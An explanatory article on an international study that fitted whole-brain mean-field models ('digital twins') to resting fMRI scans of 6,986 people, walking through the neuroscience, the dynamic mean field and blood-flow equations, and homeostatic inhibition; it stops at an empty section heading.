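# Digital brain twins of 6,986 people: how the models work and what they show about aging, dementia and the environment

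## What the researchers built, and the ideas needed to follow it

A digital brain twin is a computer model of brain activity whose parameters researchers adjust to match one person's recordings. On 23 November 2026, an international team reported in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that it had built twins of 6,986 people, aged 18 to 100, in 16 countries. Each twin simulates 90 connected brain regions, and the team fitted it to a brain scan taken while the person was at rest. The work took more than three million simulations and nearly two years of computation. The team then looked for links between the twins and the participants' age, sex, diagnosis and surroundings.

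Rubén Herzog, the first author, works at IFISC, the Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Physics and Complex Systems in Palma, Mallorca. He is also a professor of psychology at the University of the Balearic Islands, which runs the institute jointly with Spain's national research council. The corresponding author is Agustín Ibáñez, a Chilean neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin who also has posts in Santiago and Buenos Aires.

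This account of the study relies on the universities' statements and on press reports, not on the journal article, and uses separate papers to explain the method. The statements and press reports give the headline figures and the general direction of the results. They omit most of what a reader would need to judge those results, including how many of the 6,986 people were healthy and how many had each diagnosis, how large the differences between the groups were, and how well the simulated signals matched the real ones. According to Vázquez (2026), in *Crean copias digitales de los cerebros de casi 7.000 personas*, a Spanish newspaper report drawing on the news agency EFE, the team adjusted each model until its virtual signals "closely" matched the recorded patterns. According to 张 (2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the team made the two as similar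 as it could. Neither report gives a figure, and the best match the team could achieve may have been good or poor.

### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the firing of neurons indirectly, by tracking oxygen in the blood. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen, which weakens the signal from the surrounding tissue. When neurons in one area of the brain become more active, nearby vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the cells use, so the disturbance shrinks and the signal rises.

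This is the BOLD signal, short for blood-oxygen-level-dependent. It peaks around five seconds after the neural activity behind it, whereas a neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. Anything that changes the blood vessels, such as aging or high blood pressure, can change the BOLD signal even when neural activity stays the same. To reproduce a scan, a model therefore has to simulate the blood's response as well as neural activity.

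In resting-state fMRI, the person lies still in the scanner for several minutes and does no task. This suits the study because people with dementia may be unable to follow the instructions for a memory test, and hospitals in different countries can pool resting scans without first agreeing on a task. The drawback is that nobody controls what the person thinks about or whether they doze off.

The raw scan is a long series of three-dimensional images. Researchers divide the brain into regions and average the signal within each one, which leaves a single fluctuating line per region, 90 lines in this case. They can then ask which lines rise and fall together. The usual measure of this functional connectivity is the correlation between two regions $i$ and $j$:

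$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t \left(x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i\right)\left(x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \left(x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \left(x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j\right)^2}}$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the BOLD signal of region $i$ at time $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the whole scan. The correlation ranges from −1, where one signal always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise and fall together. At 0, they have no linear relation. Ninety regions make 4,005 pairs, so each person's scan yields a table of 4,005 correlations.

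Two regions can be highly correlated without being directly connected, because the activity of both may follow that of a third. Structural connectivity is the map of physical nerve-fibre connections between brain regions. Researchers usually estimate it with another kind of scan, diffusion MRI, which detects the movement of water molecules. Water moves more easily along a bundle of fibres than across it, so its motion reveals the bundle's course, but not which way signals travel in it. In whole-brain models, the structural map determines which simulated regions influence one another and how strongly. The model should then reproduce functional connectivity, among other things.

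### Excitation and inhibition

A neuron receives signals from thousands of others. Excitatory signals, which in the brain are mostly carried by the chemical glutamate, make it more likely to fire. Inhibitory signals, mostly carried by GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid), make it less likely to fire. The relation between the two is called the excitation-inhibition balance.

The brain has to keep this balance within limits. *A new mathematical model endows Digital Twins of the human brain*, a statement from Herzog's institute, IFISC, compares the regulation to a thermostat that guards against both runaway activity, which can cause epileptic seizures or damage tissue, and near-complete silence. According to the statement, the twins use the homeostatic dynamic mean field (HDMF) model, in which each simulated region adjusts its own inhibition as the simulation runs.

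An fMRI scan doesn't directly measure the balance between excitation and inhibition. A region's BOLD signal might rise because excitation has gone up or because inhibition has gone down, and the blood responds in much the same way to both. This is a main reason for building a model. The team looks for parameter values that make the simulated regions produce signals like the recorded ones, then takes the balance from the simulation. 张 reports that the team used this method to estimate the level of neural activity, its variability, and the balance. All three are inferences that depend on both the scan and the equations being a fair description of the brain.

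### Healthy aging and the three diagnoses

The study set healthy participants beside people with mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal degeneration.

In healthy aging, thinking slows somewhat, names become harder to recall, and the brain gradually loses volume. Vocabulary and general knowledge hold up well into old age, and people can still manage their own lives. Dementia is different in kind. It is any decline in memory, language, judgement or behaviour severe enough that a person can no longer manage everyday life alone, and it has many causes. In a November 2025 article on dementia and the environment for the neuroscience education site Neurotorium, Ibáñez calls the idea that dementia is a form of normal aging outdated.

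Mild cognitive impairment lies between the two. The person, or someone close to them, has noticed a decline, and tests confirm that memory or another mental ability is worse than expected for their age, but daily life continues largely as before. The term describes symptoms rather than a specific disease. Early Alzheimer's, damaged blood vessels, depression and medication can all cause it. Some people with the diagnosis develop dementia, others stay much the same for years, and some return to normal test scores, so any group of people with mild cognitive impairment is mixed.

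Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. Two proteins build up abnormally in the brain. Amyloid-beta forms plaques between neurons, and tau forms tangles inside them. This build-up starts many years before the first symptoms. Most patients first have trouble forming new memories, and later lose their way in familiar places, struggle for words and need help with ordinary tasks.

Frontotemporal degeneration is a group of diseases that damage the frontal and temporal lobes of the brain, which lie behind the forehead and beside the ears. It often begins between the ages of 45 and 65, earlier than Alzheimer's usually does. In the behavioural form, people may become tactless, impulsive or apathetic and lose interest in other people's feelings, while their memory stays fairly good at first. Doctors sometimes mistake this for a psychiatric illness. In the language forms, speech becomes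 halting and laboured, or the patient forgets what words mean.

### The exposome and the brain age gap

The exposome is the sum of the physical and social conditions a person is exposed to over a lifetime. The term comes from environmental health research and is meant as a counterpart to the genome. Ibáñez lists air pollution, toxins, infections, diet and climate as physical conditions. His social examples include family environment, education, income and status, discrimination, and neighbourhood. He treats the effects of these conditions as accumulating and interacting from conception onwards, whereas older research tended to study one risk factor at a time.

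That makes the exposome hard to study, as he acknowledges. Many long-term studies recruit people only in middle or old age and rely on their memories of childhood, which can be biased. Harmful conditions also tend to occur together. Poor people often eat badly and live under stress, so a researcher who finds a link between poverty and dementia cannot easily tell whether the cause is poverty itself, diet or stress. Any comparison between brain scans and living conditions has the same problem, including the one in the twin study.

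Earlier work on environment and the brain, some of it by Ibáñez and his colleagues, relied on another measure, the brain age gap. Researchers train a statistical model on many people's brain data until it can predict a person's age. They then apply it to someone new and subtract:

brain age gap = predicted age − actual age

If the model predicts 66 for a woman of 60, her gap is +6 years, and researchers would say her brain looks older than she is. Trinity College Dublin's *Research reveals environmental and disease factors can speed up the brain’s biological* (2024) lists pollution and social or health inequalities among the possible influences on this gap. Ibáñez also led a larger, later study of 18,701 people in 34 countries. BarcelonaBeta Brain Research Centre's *How the environment influences biological brain ageing* (2026) reports the study's main finding, that a person's surroundings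 can speed up or slow down brain aging and that their combined effect is far more powerful than that of any single factor.

The brain age gap conveniently reduces a whole scan to one number, but a gap of six years doesn't show what has changed in the brain. Part of the gap is also error, since no model predicts age perfectly even in healthy people. The twins are meant to describe the brain more fully. Their parameters represent biological properties, such as the strength of inhibition in a region, so a difference between two people suggests a mechanism that other researchers could test.

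### What "twin" means here

Engineers use "digital twin" for a computer model of one particular machine, such as a jet engine, that they keep updated with measurements from the real one. Neuroscientists and journalists have adopted the term, some more strictly than others. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) defines a twin as a recreation of a single brain that would learn, adapt and respond as the original does. *Digital twins of the brain to improve treatment outcomes*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, uses the term in a more practical sense. It describes a project on electrical brain stimulation in which researchers build and test a model from a patient's scans, use it to choose where and how strongly to stimulate, and keep updating it with new data.

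The 6,986 twins fall well short of the first definition and do not yet meet the second. Each simulates average activity in 90 brain regions, using equations for groups of neurons that excite and inhibit one another. Ibáñez, quoted by Vázquez, says only that the team adjusts the model until it reproduces "aspects" of the brain activity specific to each participant. The headline above his words is much stronger, promising digital copies of brains for investigating the human mind. According to Vazquez (2026), in *Crean gemelos digitales de casi 7 mil cerebros para estudiar el envejecimiento*, a report on the Mexican site *Investigación y Desarrollo*, the scientists have said plainly that the twins are not exact copies of a mind and give no access to thoughts or memories.

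The models represent the average activity of each of 90 brain regions, not the activity of individual neurons. The human cerebral cortex holds about 16 billion neurons, so each average covers something like a hundred million cells or more. Averaging loses anything that depends on the pattern of firing among individual cells, as a particular memory presumably does.

To build a twin, the researchers first write down equations based on what biologists know about neurons, then adjust the parameters to fit the person. A trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, instead starts with a very large number of adjustable weights and learns useful values for them from examples. It might become good at telling an Alzheimer's scan from a healthy one, but no single weight in it would correspond to anything in the brain. Because a twin's parameters do correspond to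 features of the brain, researchers can use it for virtual experiments. They can turn down the inhibition in one region, for example, and run the simulation again to see what happens to the other 89. The real brain might not respond in the same way, and 张 reports that the team has yet to test whether the twins can predict how a person changes over time or after a treatment.

### The gaps the team set out to fill

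The researchers present their work as an answer to several weaknesses in earlier studies of brain disease, including the reliance on group averages. Coronel-Oliveros, Gatica and colleagues, including Herzog, point out in *An integrated computational approach for diversity-sensitive personalized medicine* (2025) that brain disorders with different mechanisms often produce overlapping symptoms. Averaging can hide these differences. If one patient has too much activity in a brain region and another has too little, their average may look healthy. A separate model for each person preserves the difference. However, the main results so far are comparisons between groups and associations across the whole sample, so the benefit to individual patients has yet to be shown.

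Samples have also been small and narrow. *Computational whole-body-exposome models for global precision brain health* (2025) argues that limited cohorts and poorly integrated datasets dominate research worldwide. Ibáñez adds that most exposome evidence comes from high-income countries, and that long-term data are scarce from Africa, Latin America and South Asia, where people face different hazards, including infectious disease, displacement and violence. A sample of nearly 7,000 people in 16 countries is a clear improvement in scale. That averages about 437 people per country, but the team's public statements include no breakdown, and a few countries may have supplied most of the scans.

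Earlier models of the brain also tended to leave out the environment. The twin study includes it, but according to press reports, the team first fits each model to a person's scan and only then looks for associations between the fitted values and measures such as air pollution. The reported description of how a twin produces its signals has no term for air pollution.

Scientists have often found computational studies of the brain hard to reproduce. This team has made much of its material public, though reports differ on how much. 张 mentions the code and the model parameters, while Vazquez lists the data, the code and the more than three million simulations. With the code and parameters, another group can rerun any of the twins and experiment on it. To check whether repeating the fitting gives the same result, that group would also need the original scans and a great deal of computing time.

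## How the equations simulate a brain region and its scan signal

The twins use the dynamic mean field (DMF) model, which describes each brain region by the average activity of one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons. The model repeats a short calculation thousands of times for every simulated second. The current flowing into a population determines how fast its neurons fire. Their firing opens channels at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, and the open channels set the current for the next step. A second set of equations turns the neural activity into a BOLD signal.

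The equations and constants below come from *Neural mass modeling for the masses* (Herzog, Mediano and colleagues, 2024), which presents a faster way to run the model and was co-written by the twin study's first author. The twins use the extended HDMF form, and some of their constants may differ.

### From thousands of neurons to two populations

The model began as an account of how monkeys decide which way dots on a screen are moving. In experiments, the monkeys reported the direction with a glance. An earlier computer model had reproduced their behaviour with 2,000 simulated neurons, each with its own voltage and firing times. That network was too complicated to analyse thoroughly, so Wong and Wang, in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (2006), looked for a smaller system that behaved in much the same way.

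The first step was the mean-field approximation. A neuron in a large population receives signals from so many others that their total behaves like a steady average with random fluctuations around it. If all the neurons of one type receive statistically similar input, a single typical unit can represent the whole population. This reduced the model from 2,000 neurons to four populations described by 11 variables.

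The second step relied on the NMDA receptor being the slowest part of the network. This is a type of glutamate receptor whose effect takes about 100 milliseconds to fade. Everything else settles much faster, so Wong and Wang treated the fast variables as if they were always settled. After two further simplifications, two variables remained, one for the neurons favouring left and one for those favouring right.

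In *Resting-State Functional Connectivity Emerges from Structurally and Dynamically Shaped Slow Linear Fluctuations* (2013), Deco, Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues applied the same reduction to 66 regions of the human cortex, with a single equation per region. In *How Local Excitation–Inhibition Ratio Impacts the Whole Brain Dynamics* (2014), Deco, Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues gave each region separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, so that they could adjust inhibition region by region. Herzog and colleagues use the 2014 version.

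Averaging greatly reduces the number of equations. The detailed network behind the 2014 model has 13,200 neurons, 200 per region, with several equations for each neuron. The DMF model replaces these with two equations per region, or 132 in all. A 90-region model needs 180. Averaging also suits the data, because a scan supplies only one signal per region, too little to determine the settings of thousands of separate neurons. Deco and colleagues report that the reduced model preserves both the average activity of the detailed network and the correlations within it. This shows that little was lost in the simplification, but it doesn't test either model against a real brain.

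### One region, step by step

The first pair of equations adds up the current reaching each population in region $i$. The superscripts E and I mark the excitatory and inhibitory populations:

$$I_i^{E}=W_E I_0+w_+J_{\mathrm{NMDA}}S_i^{E}+G\,J_{\mathrm{NMDA}}\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}S_j^{E}-J_iS_i^{I}$$

$$I_i^{I}=W_I I_0+J_{\mathrm{NMDA}}S_i^{E}-S_i^{I}$$

$S_i^{E}$ and $S_i^{I}$ are the synaptic activities of the two populations. $S_i^{E}$ can be read as the fraction of the region's excitatory channels that are open, from 0 to 1.

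The excitatory population receives four currents. The first is a constant background that represents everything outside the model. The second comes from the population itself, because its neurons excite one another. The third comes from other regions. The nerve-fibre connection from region $j$ to region $i$ has strength $C_{ij}$, and a single number, the global coupling $G$, multiplies every such connection. The fourth is inhibition from the region's own inhibitory population. Its strength, $J_i$, can differ between regions, and researchers set it so that each excitatory population fires about three times a second at rest.

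The inhibitory population also receives a constant background and is excited by its excitatory neighbours. The last term is its inhibition of itself.

The next equation turns current into a firing rate $r$, in spikes per second (Hz):

$$r=\frac{g\,(I-I_{\mathrm{thr}})}{1-\exp\left[-d\,g\,(I-I_{\mathrm{thr}})\right]}$$

Both populations use this equation, with different constants. $I_{\mathrm{thr}}$ is a threshold current, $g$ sets how steeply the firing rate climbs above it, and $d$ sets how sharply the curve bends there. For the excitatory population, a current of 0.35 nanoamperes (nA) gives about 1.3 Hz, the threshold of 0.403 nA gives about 6 Hz, and 0.45 nA gives about 16 Hz. Far below the threshold the population is almost silent, and well above it the rate rises nearly in a straight line. A resting region operates near the threshold, where a small change in current makes a large difference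 to the rate.

Wong and Wang chose the constants in this function to match the theoretical response of a single neuron receiving noisy input. They found that the match was especially good when the noise was large and the firing rate moderate. The same constants are still used for every region of the human brain.

The last pair of equations describes how synaptic activity changes over time:

$$\frac{dS_i^{E}}{dt}=-\frac{S_i^{E}}{\tau_E}+\left(1-S_i^{E}\right)\gamma\,r_i^{E}+\sigma\nu_i(t)$$

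$$\frac{dS_i^{I}}{dt}=-\frac{S_i^{I}}{\tau_I}+r_i^{I}+\sigma\nu_i(t)$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of synaptic activity. The first term on the right makes this activity fade, with a time constant $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds for excitation and 10 milliseconds for inhibition. The second makes it grow as neurons fire. In the excitatory equation, the factor $1-S_i^{E}$ is the fraction of channels still closed. As this fraction shrinks, each extra spike has less effect, so excitation levels off.

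If the firing rate stays constant and the noise is ignored, the two terms eventually cancel, and excitatory activity settles at

$$S^{E}=\frac{\gamma\tau_E r^{E}}{1+\gamma\tau_E r^{E}}$$

At 3.4 Hz this gives 0.179, the same figure Herzog and colleagues obtained by simulating unconnected regions. At 10 Hz it gives 0.39, so when firing roughly triples, synaptic activity only a little more than doubles.

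| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $I_0$ | background current | 0.382 nA |
| $W_E$, $W_I$ | scaling of the background for each population | 1; 0.7 |
| $w_+$ | strength of the excitatory population's effect on itself | 1.4 |
| $J_{\mathrm{NMDA}}$ | strength of excitatory synapses | 0.15 nA |
| $I_{\mathrm{thr}}$ | threshold current (E; I) | 0.403; 0.288 nA |
| $g$ | steepness of the response (E; I) | 310; 615 Hz per nA |
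| $d$ | sharpness of the bend at the threshold (E; I) | 0.16; 0.087 s |
| $\gamma$ | how readily firing opens excitatory channels | 0.641 |
| $\tau_E$, $\tau_I$ | time constants of excitation and inhibition | 100; 10 ms |
| $\sigma$ | size of the noise | 0.01 nA |

The remaining term, $\sigma\nu_i(t)$, is noise. At each step the computer draws random numbers from a bell curve, independently for each region, and uses them to shift the synaptic activity slightly up or down. Without this noise, a resting region would settle at a constant value, its BOLD signal would be flat, and there would be no correlations to compare with a scan. Deco and colleagues concluded in 2013 that functional connectivity at rest arises from such noise. A random rise in one region spreads along the connections and raises the activity of others, so their signals fluctuate together.

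Nobody has measured the size of this noise directly, and modellers choose different values. In *Multiscale dynamic mean field (MDMF) model relates resting-state brain dynamics*, Naskar, Vattikonda and colleagues (2021) set it at a tenth of the value in the table. Their model also differs in tying synaptic activity to the concentrations of glutamate and GABA. They advance the simulation in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so ten minutes of brain activity takes six million steps.

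### One number for the strength of all connections

Researchers can estimate from diffusion MRI that one fibre bundle is twice as dense as another, but not how much current either delivers. The structural map therefore supplies only relative connection strengths. The global coupling $G$ converts these strengths into currents, and researchers adjust it when they fit the model to a scan.

When $G$ is close to zero, each region's activity follows its own noise, so the simulated correlations are close to zero and lack the pattern of strong and weak links seen in a real scan. As $G$ grows, a fluctuation in one region reaches its neighbours before it fades, and the simulated functional connectivity begins to reflect the structural map.

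When $G$ is too large, regions keep raising one another's firing until activity grows out of control. Deco and colleagues located the limits by raising $G$ in a 66-region model. With the same inhibitory strength in every region, the equations gained a second, unstable pattern of activity once $G$ passed 1.47. When they adjusted inhibition region by region, the quiet resting state persisted until $G$ reached 4.45. Above that, inhibition could no longer offset the excitation from other regions, and activity rose uncontrollably.

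They then compared both versions with the average of 48 resting scans from 24 young adults. The version with uniform inhibition matched the data best at $G=1.3$, just below its limit. This makes it fragile, because a slightly larger coupling changes its behaviour completely. The version with adjusted inhibition matched the data more closely. Its best match was at $G=3.3$, well inside the stable range, and a wide span of nearby values did almost as well.

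The value of $G$ has meaning only within the model that produced it. It depends on how researchers scale the structural map and on how many regions the map has, because a region with more neighbours receives more current at the same $G$. Naskar and colleagues, who used 68 regions and a different map, found the best match at 0.69. Two people's values are comparable only if everything else in their models is the same.

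### An illustration with three regions

Three regions are enough to show how these parts work together. The numbers in this example come from the equations above with the noise switched off, and they don't describe a real brain.

Regions A, B and C form a chain, with two-way connections between A and B and between B and C, but no direct link between A and C. Each connection has strength 0.2, and $G$ is 1. Inhibition is set so that all three regions rest at 3.1 Hz, with excitatory synaptic activity of 0.164. The excitatory population of A then receives an extra 0.02 nA, the amount Deco and colleagues used to imitate a task.

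The current into A rises from 0.377 to 0.397 nA, still just below the threshold, and A's firing rate rises to 5.4 Hz. The faster firing opens more channels, so the population excites itself further. Inhibition also grows, but not enough to cancel the increase. A settles at 9.5 Hz, with synaptic activity of 0.378.

The extra current that B receives from A is the coupling, times the synaptic strength, times the connection strength, times the change in A's synaptic activity:

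$$1\times0.15\times0.2\times(0.378-0.164)\approx0.0064\ \text{nA}$$

That is about a third of the original push. B's firing rate rises to 4.4 Hz and its synaptic activity to 0.218. B sends 0.0016 nA to C and the same amount back to A, and C settles at 3.4 Hz. The figures for A and B already include the signals they receive back.

C has responded to A although no fibre joins them. If A's input varied at random, C would follow weakly and their signals would be correlated.

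Repeating the calculation with other values of $G$ shows the effect of the coupling. The inhibition is reset each time so that all three regions still start at 3.1 Hz.

| Global coupling $G$ | A after the push | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 Hz | 3.1 Hz | 3.1 Hz |
| 1 | 9.5 Hz | 4.4 Hz | 3.4 Hz |
| 2 | 11.0 Hz | 6.7 Hz | 4.7 Hz |

With no coupling, the push affects only A. Doubling $G$ from 1 to 2 nearly triples the rise in B and increases the rise in C more than fivefold, because the regions also amplify one another's responses. A responds slightly less at $G=1$ than with no coupling, because keeping it at 3.1 Hz despite the current from B requires stronger inhibition, which also dampens its response to the push. At $G=2$, the extra excitation returning from B outweighs the stronger inhibition.

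### From neural activity to a BOLD signal

The firing rates in this example can't be compared directly with a scan, because fMRI records the blood's response to neural activity. DMF studies usually simulate that response with the Balloon-Windkessel model. According to *BOLD Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy*, the original balloon model calculated the BOLD signal from blood flow, and Friston and colleagues later added the step from neural activity to blood flow.

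The model tracks four quantities in each region: a signal $u$ that widens the blood vessels, the inflow $f$ of blood, the volume $v$ of blood in the small veins, and the amount $q$ of deoxygenated haemoglobin in those veins. The last three are divided by their resting values, so each equals 1 at rest.

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=z_i-\kappa u_i-\gamma_b(f_i-1),\qquad \frac{df_i}{dt}=u_i$$

$$\tau_b\frac{dv_i}{dt}=f_i-v_i^{1/\alpha}$$

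$$\tau_b\frac{dq_i}{dt}=f_i\,\frac{1-(1-\rho)^{1/f_i}}{\rho}-v_i^{1/\alpha}\,\frac{q_i}{v_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neural activity that drives the response. The constant $\kappa$ sets how fast the widening signal fades, and $\gamma_b$ sets how strongly increased flow suppresses it. Together they make blood flow behave like a weight on a damped spring, which overshoots and swings back before settling. *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function, and Implications for Granger Causality* puts this oscillation at about 0.09 Hz, or one cycle every 11 seconds.

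The third equation treats the veins as a balloon. When more blood flows in than out, they swell, and as they swell they push blood out faster. As *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM* explains, $\tau_b$ is the average time blood takes to pass through the veins, and $\alpha$ represents the stiffness of their walls. The fourth equation calculates how quickly the amount of oxygen-depleted haemoglobin in the veins changes, by subtracting what leaves from what arrives. It contains $\rho$, the share of oxygen that the tissue extracts at rest.

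A final formula combines volume and depleted haemoglobin into the simulated BOLD signal $B_i$:

$$B_i=V_0\left[k_1(1-q_i)+k_2\left(1-\frac{q_i}{v_i}\right)+k_3(1-v_i)\right]$$

$V_0$ is the share of the tissue that blood occupies at rest, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are constants estimated from data. When extra blood flow washes out depleted haemoglobin, $q_i$ falls and the signal rises. For a 90-region model, this stage adds 360 differential equations to the 180 that describe the neurons.

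Much of the neural activity does not show up in the scan signal. Vallet, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis enlightens effects of connectivity in a Neural Mass Model*, switched the background current of one simulated region between 0.382 and 0.482 nA every few seconds. Synaptic activity adjusted almost at once, but the BOLD signal lagged. The blood-flow stage removes nearly all fluctuations faster than about once a second. The scanner then samples what remains. In the recordings that Deco and colleagues used, it took one image every two seconds, or one for every 20,000 simulation steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

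Some of the lost detail may matter. In *Revealing the Relevant Spatiotemporal Scale Underlying Whole-Brain Dynamics*, Kobeleva, López-González and colleagues (2021) fitted a DMF model to resting scans and examined the simulated neural activity at time scales from 10 milliseconds to 3 seconds. Switching between brain networks was most varied at around 150 milliseconds, far too fast for fMRI to capture. It was also most varied with about 300 regions, more than three times as many as the twins have. But the fast activity was simulated, and the scans used to fit the model could not show whether real brains behave this way.

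Only the excitatory population drives the simulated blood flow. Herzog and colleagues feed its firing rate into the blood-flow equations, while Deco and colleagues use its synaptic activity. Inhibitory neurons therefore affect the simulated scan only by reducing excitatory activity.

Herzog and colleagues and Kobeleva and colleagues both took the blood-flow constants from earlier work instead of fitting them to each person. This may do little harm in a sample of healthy young adults, but the effect could be larger in the twin study, which covers a much wider range of ages. If the twin study also uses the same constants for everyone, a difference between two people's blood vessels could appear in their twins as a difference in neural activity.

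### What the model leaves out

The most obvious simplification is that the standard model uses the same equations and constants for every region. A region that processes vision differs from one that supports memory only in its connections and its inhibitory strength. Real regions also differ in their mix of cell types and in how densely neurons connect within them. Some newer models relax the assumption. For example, the model in *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling* lets the strength of the connections inside a region vary across the brain, but this requires estimating more numbers from the same scan.

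In the model, signals also travel between regions instantly. Real fibres carry signals with a delay, and Deco and colleagues acknowledge that these delays probably shape the brain's activity, for instance by producing oscillations. They left the delays out partly because including them would add another unknown, the conduction speed. *Personalized Connectome-Based Modeling in Patients with Semi-Acute Phase TBI*, a study of brain injury, added delays to otherwise nearly identical equations.

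Long-range connections reach only excitatory populations, so a more active region can only raise activity in the regions it connects to, as A did in the illustration. But in brain scans of people deliberately suppressing a memory or an impulse, activity rises in control regions at the front of the brain and falls in the regions they act on. Vallet and colleagues analysed four ways of wiring a control region and a target region together, and found that the control region could reduce the target's activity only in the two where its signals reached the target's inhibitory neurons. The standard wiring, in which the two regions excite each other, could not produce the effect. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* describes models of 650 people with long-range connections to inhibitory neurons.

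Finally, the model depends on a structural map with known gaps. Deco and colleagues name missing connections as the main reason their simulated correlations did not match the real ones more closely. Diffusion MRI misses many of the fibres that join the two halves of the brain and detects connections between nearby regions more easily than between distant ones. Their map also left out the structures beneath the cortex, including the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex and helps shape its activity at rest. Adding these structures only partly solves the problem, because the thalamus is organised differently from the cortex and the equations were derived for cortical circuits.

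## How each simulated region keeps its activity stable

In the DMF model, every connection from another region brings in excitation, so a region with many strong connections receives far more than a region with few. If its own inhibition doesn't offset this, it fires too fast and passes the excess on to the regions it connects to. Strengthening inhibition everywhere prevents this, but the poorly connected regions then almost stop firing. Each region therefore needs its own amount of inhibition, which the HDMF model finds while the simulation runs.

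### Why well-connected regions need more inhibition

The three-region chain from the previous section shows the problem. B has two connections, while A and C have one each. An unconnected region needs an inhibitory strength $J_i$ of 1.01 to rest at 3.1 Hz. If all three regions have that value and the global coupling $G$ is 1, B settles above 8 Hz and its neighbours at almost 6 Hz. At $G=2$, B fires at about 29 Hz and the other two at about 18 Hz.

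The equations also show how much inhibition each region should have. When all regions fire at the same resting rate, they all have the same synaptic activity, and the extra excitation a region receives depends only on the total strength of its connections. Matching that extra excitation with extra inhibition gives

$$J_i=J_0+\frac{J_{\mathrm{NMDA}}\,S^{E}}{S^{I}}\;G\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}$$

Here $J_0$ is the inhibitory strength for an unconnected region, 1.01. At 3.1 Hz, $S^{E}$ is 0.164 and $S^{I}$ is 0.039, so the fraction is 0.63. At $G=1$, A and C need an inhibitory strength of 1.13 and B needs 1.26. At $G=2$, A and C need 1.26 and B needs 1.51. An unconnected region with an inhibitory strength of 1.51 would fire only 1.3 times a second.

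In a real structural map the differences are much larger, because connection strengths span several orders of magnitude. Stasinski, Taher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Homeodynamic feedback inhibition control in whole-brain simulations* that such a map can drive some regions to their maximum activity or make firing rates vary widely between regions. In recordings from living brains, excitatory neurons fire at around 3 Hz, with little variation between regions. Lowering $G$ would reduce the activity in the simulation, but it would also weaken the interactions that produce functional connectivity, so $G$ alone can't set both the excitability of the regions and the strength of their interactions.

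### Setting inhibition in advance

Deco and colleagues dealt with this using feedback inhibition control. Before the main simulation, the researcher works out how much inhibition each region needs to reach a common firing rate, and keeps those values fixed. This adjustment allowed their 66-region model to stay stable at much stronger coupling. According to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, a paper on recovery after stroke, it also helped the model predict functional connectivity over a wider range of settings. *High-order functional redundancy in ageing explained via alterations in the connectome* describes a DMF model of aging that uses a quicker version of the method. A linear procedure that Herzog and colleagues proposed sets the inhibition strengths, which hold excitatory firing at about 3 Hz.

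However, the precomputed values suit only one set of conditions. In the formula above, the required inhibition depends on the coupling, the strength of the excitatory synapses and the structural map, so changing any of them makes the old values wrong. The required inhibition also depends on background input. In the earlier illustration, an extra 0.02 nA more than tripled the firing rate of an unconnected region, from 3.1 to 9.9 Hz, because its inhibition stayed the same.

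Coronel-Oliveros, Lehue and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with a different set of equations in *A multi-frequency whole-brain neural mass model with homeostatic feedback inhibition*. In their model, the inhibition a region needs also increases linearly with the total strength of its connections, but the slope depends on the coupling and on the mix of neuron types inside each region. Researchers therefore have to recalculate the inhibition whenever they change either one.

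This matters in practice because the team wants others to use the twins to simulate drugs and other interventions. According to IFISC, models with fixed inhibition often lost their synchrony or crashed when researchers simulated drugs, metabolic changes or fluctuations in the network.

### Letting inhibition adjust itself

The alternative is to make inhibitory strength a variable that changes with the region's own activity. Modellers call this inhibitory synaptic plasticity. IFISC describes the HDMF rule only in words, as automatic feedback, so its exact formula may differ from the one below, which is the usual form in related models, written with the symbols of the DMF equations:

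$$\frac{dJ_i}{dt}=\eta\,r_i^{I}\left(r_i^{E}-\rho\right)$$

The target rate $\rho$ is the average firing rate at which the excitatory population should settle. The bracket is positive when the population fires faster than $\rho$, so inhibition grows, and negative when it fires more slowly, so inhibition shrinks. As long as the inhibitory neurons are active, $J_i$ stops changing only when $r_i^{E}$ equals $\rho$.

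The learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly inhibition responds. The formula also multiplies the change by $r_i^{I}$, the firing rate of the inhibitory population, so the synapses change faster when the inhibitory neurons fire more and don't change at all when those neurons are silent.

If a region fires too fast for any reason, such as a strong connection, a simulated drug or a higher coupling, its inhibition grows until the rate returns to the target. The researcher no longer has to calculate the right level of inhibition for each case, but does have to choose a target rate. Recordings suggest a target of about 3 Hz. The 650 personal models in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* use 4 Hz, while Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues use 2.5 Hz.

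Stasinski and colleagues trace the rule to earlier work by Vogels. *Local inhibitory plasticity tunes global brain dynamics* (2014) applied the rule to whole-brain simulations and reported that it kept activity stable across different brain configurations and brought simulated functional connectivity closer to real scans. Some later models replace $\eta$ with its inverse, a time constant, so a longer time constant means slower learning. They include the models in *Hemispheric-Specific Coupling Improves Modeling of Functional Connectivity Using Wilson-Cowan Dynamics* (2025) and in a study of sleep, *Noradrenaline and acetylcholine shape functional connectivity organization of NREM substages*.

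### Four updates, worked through

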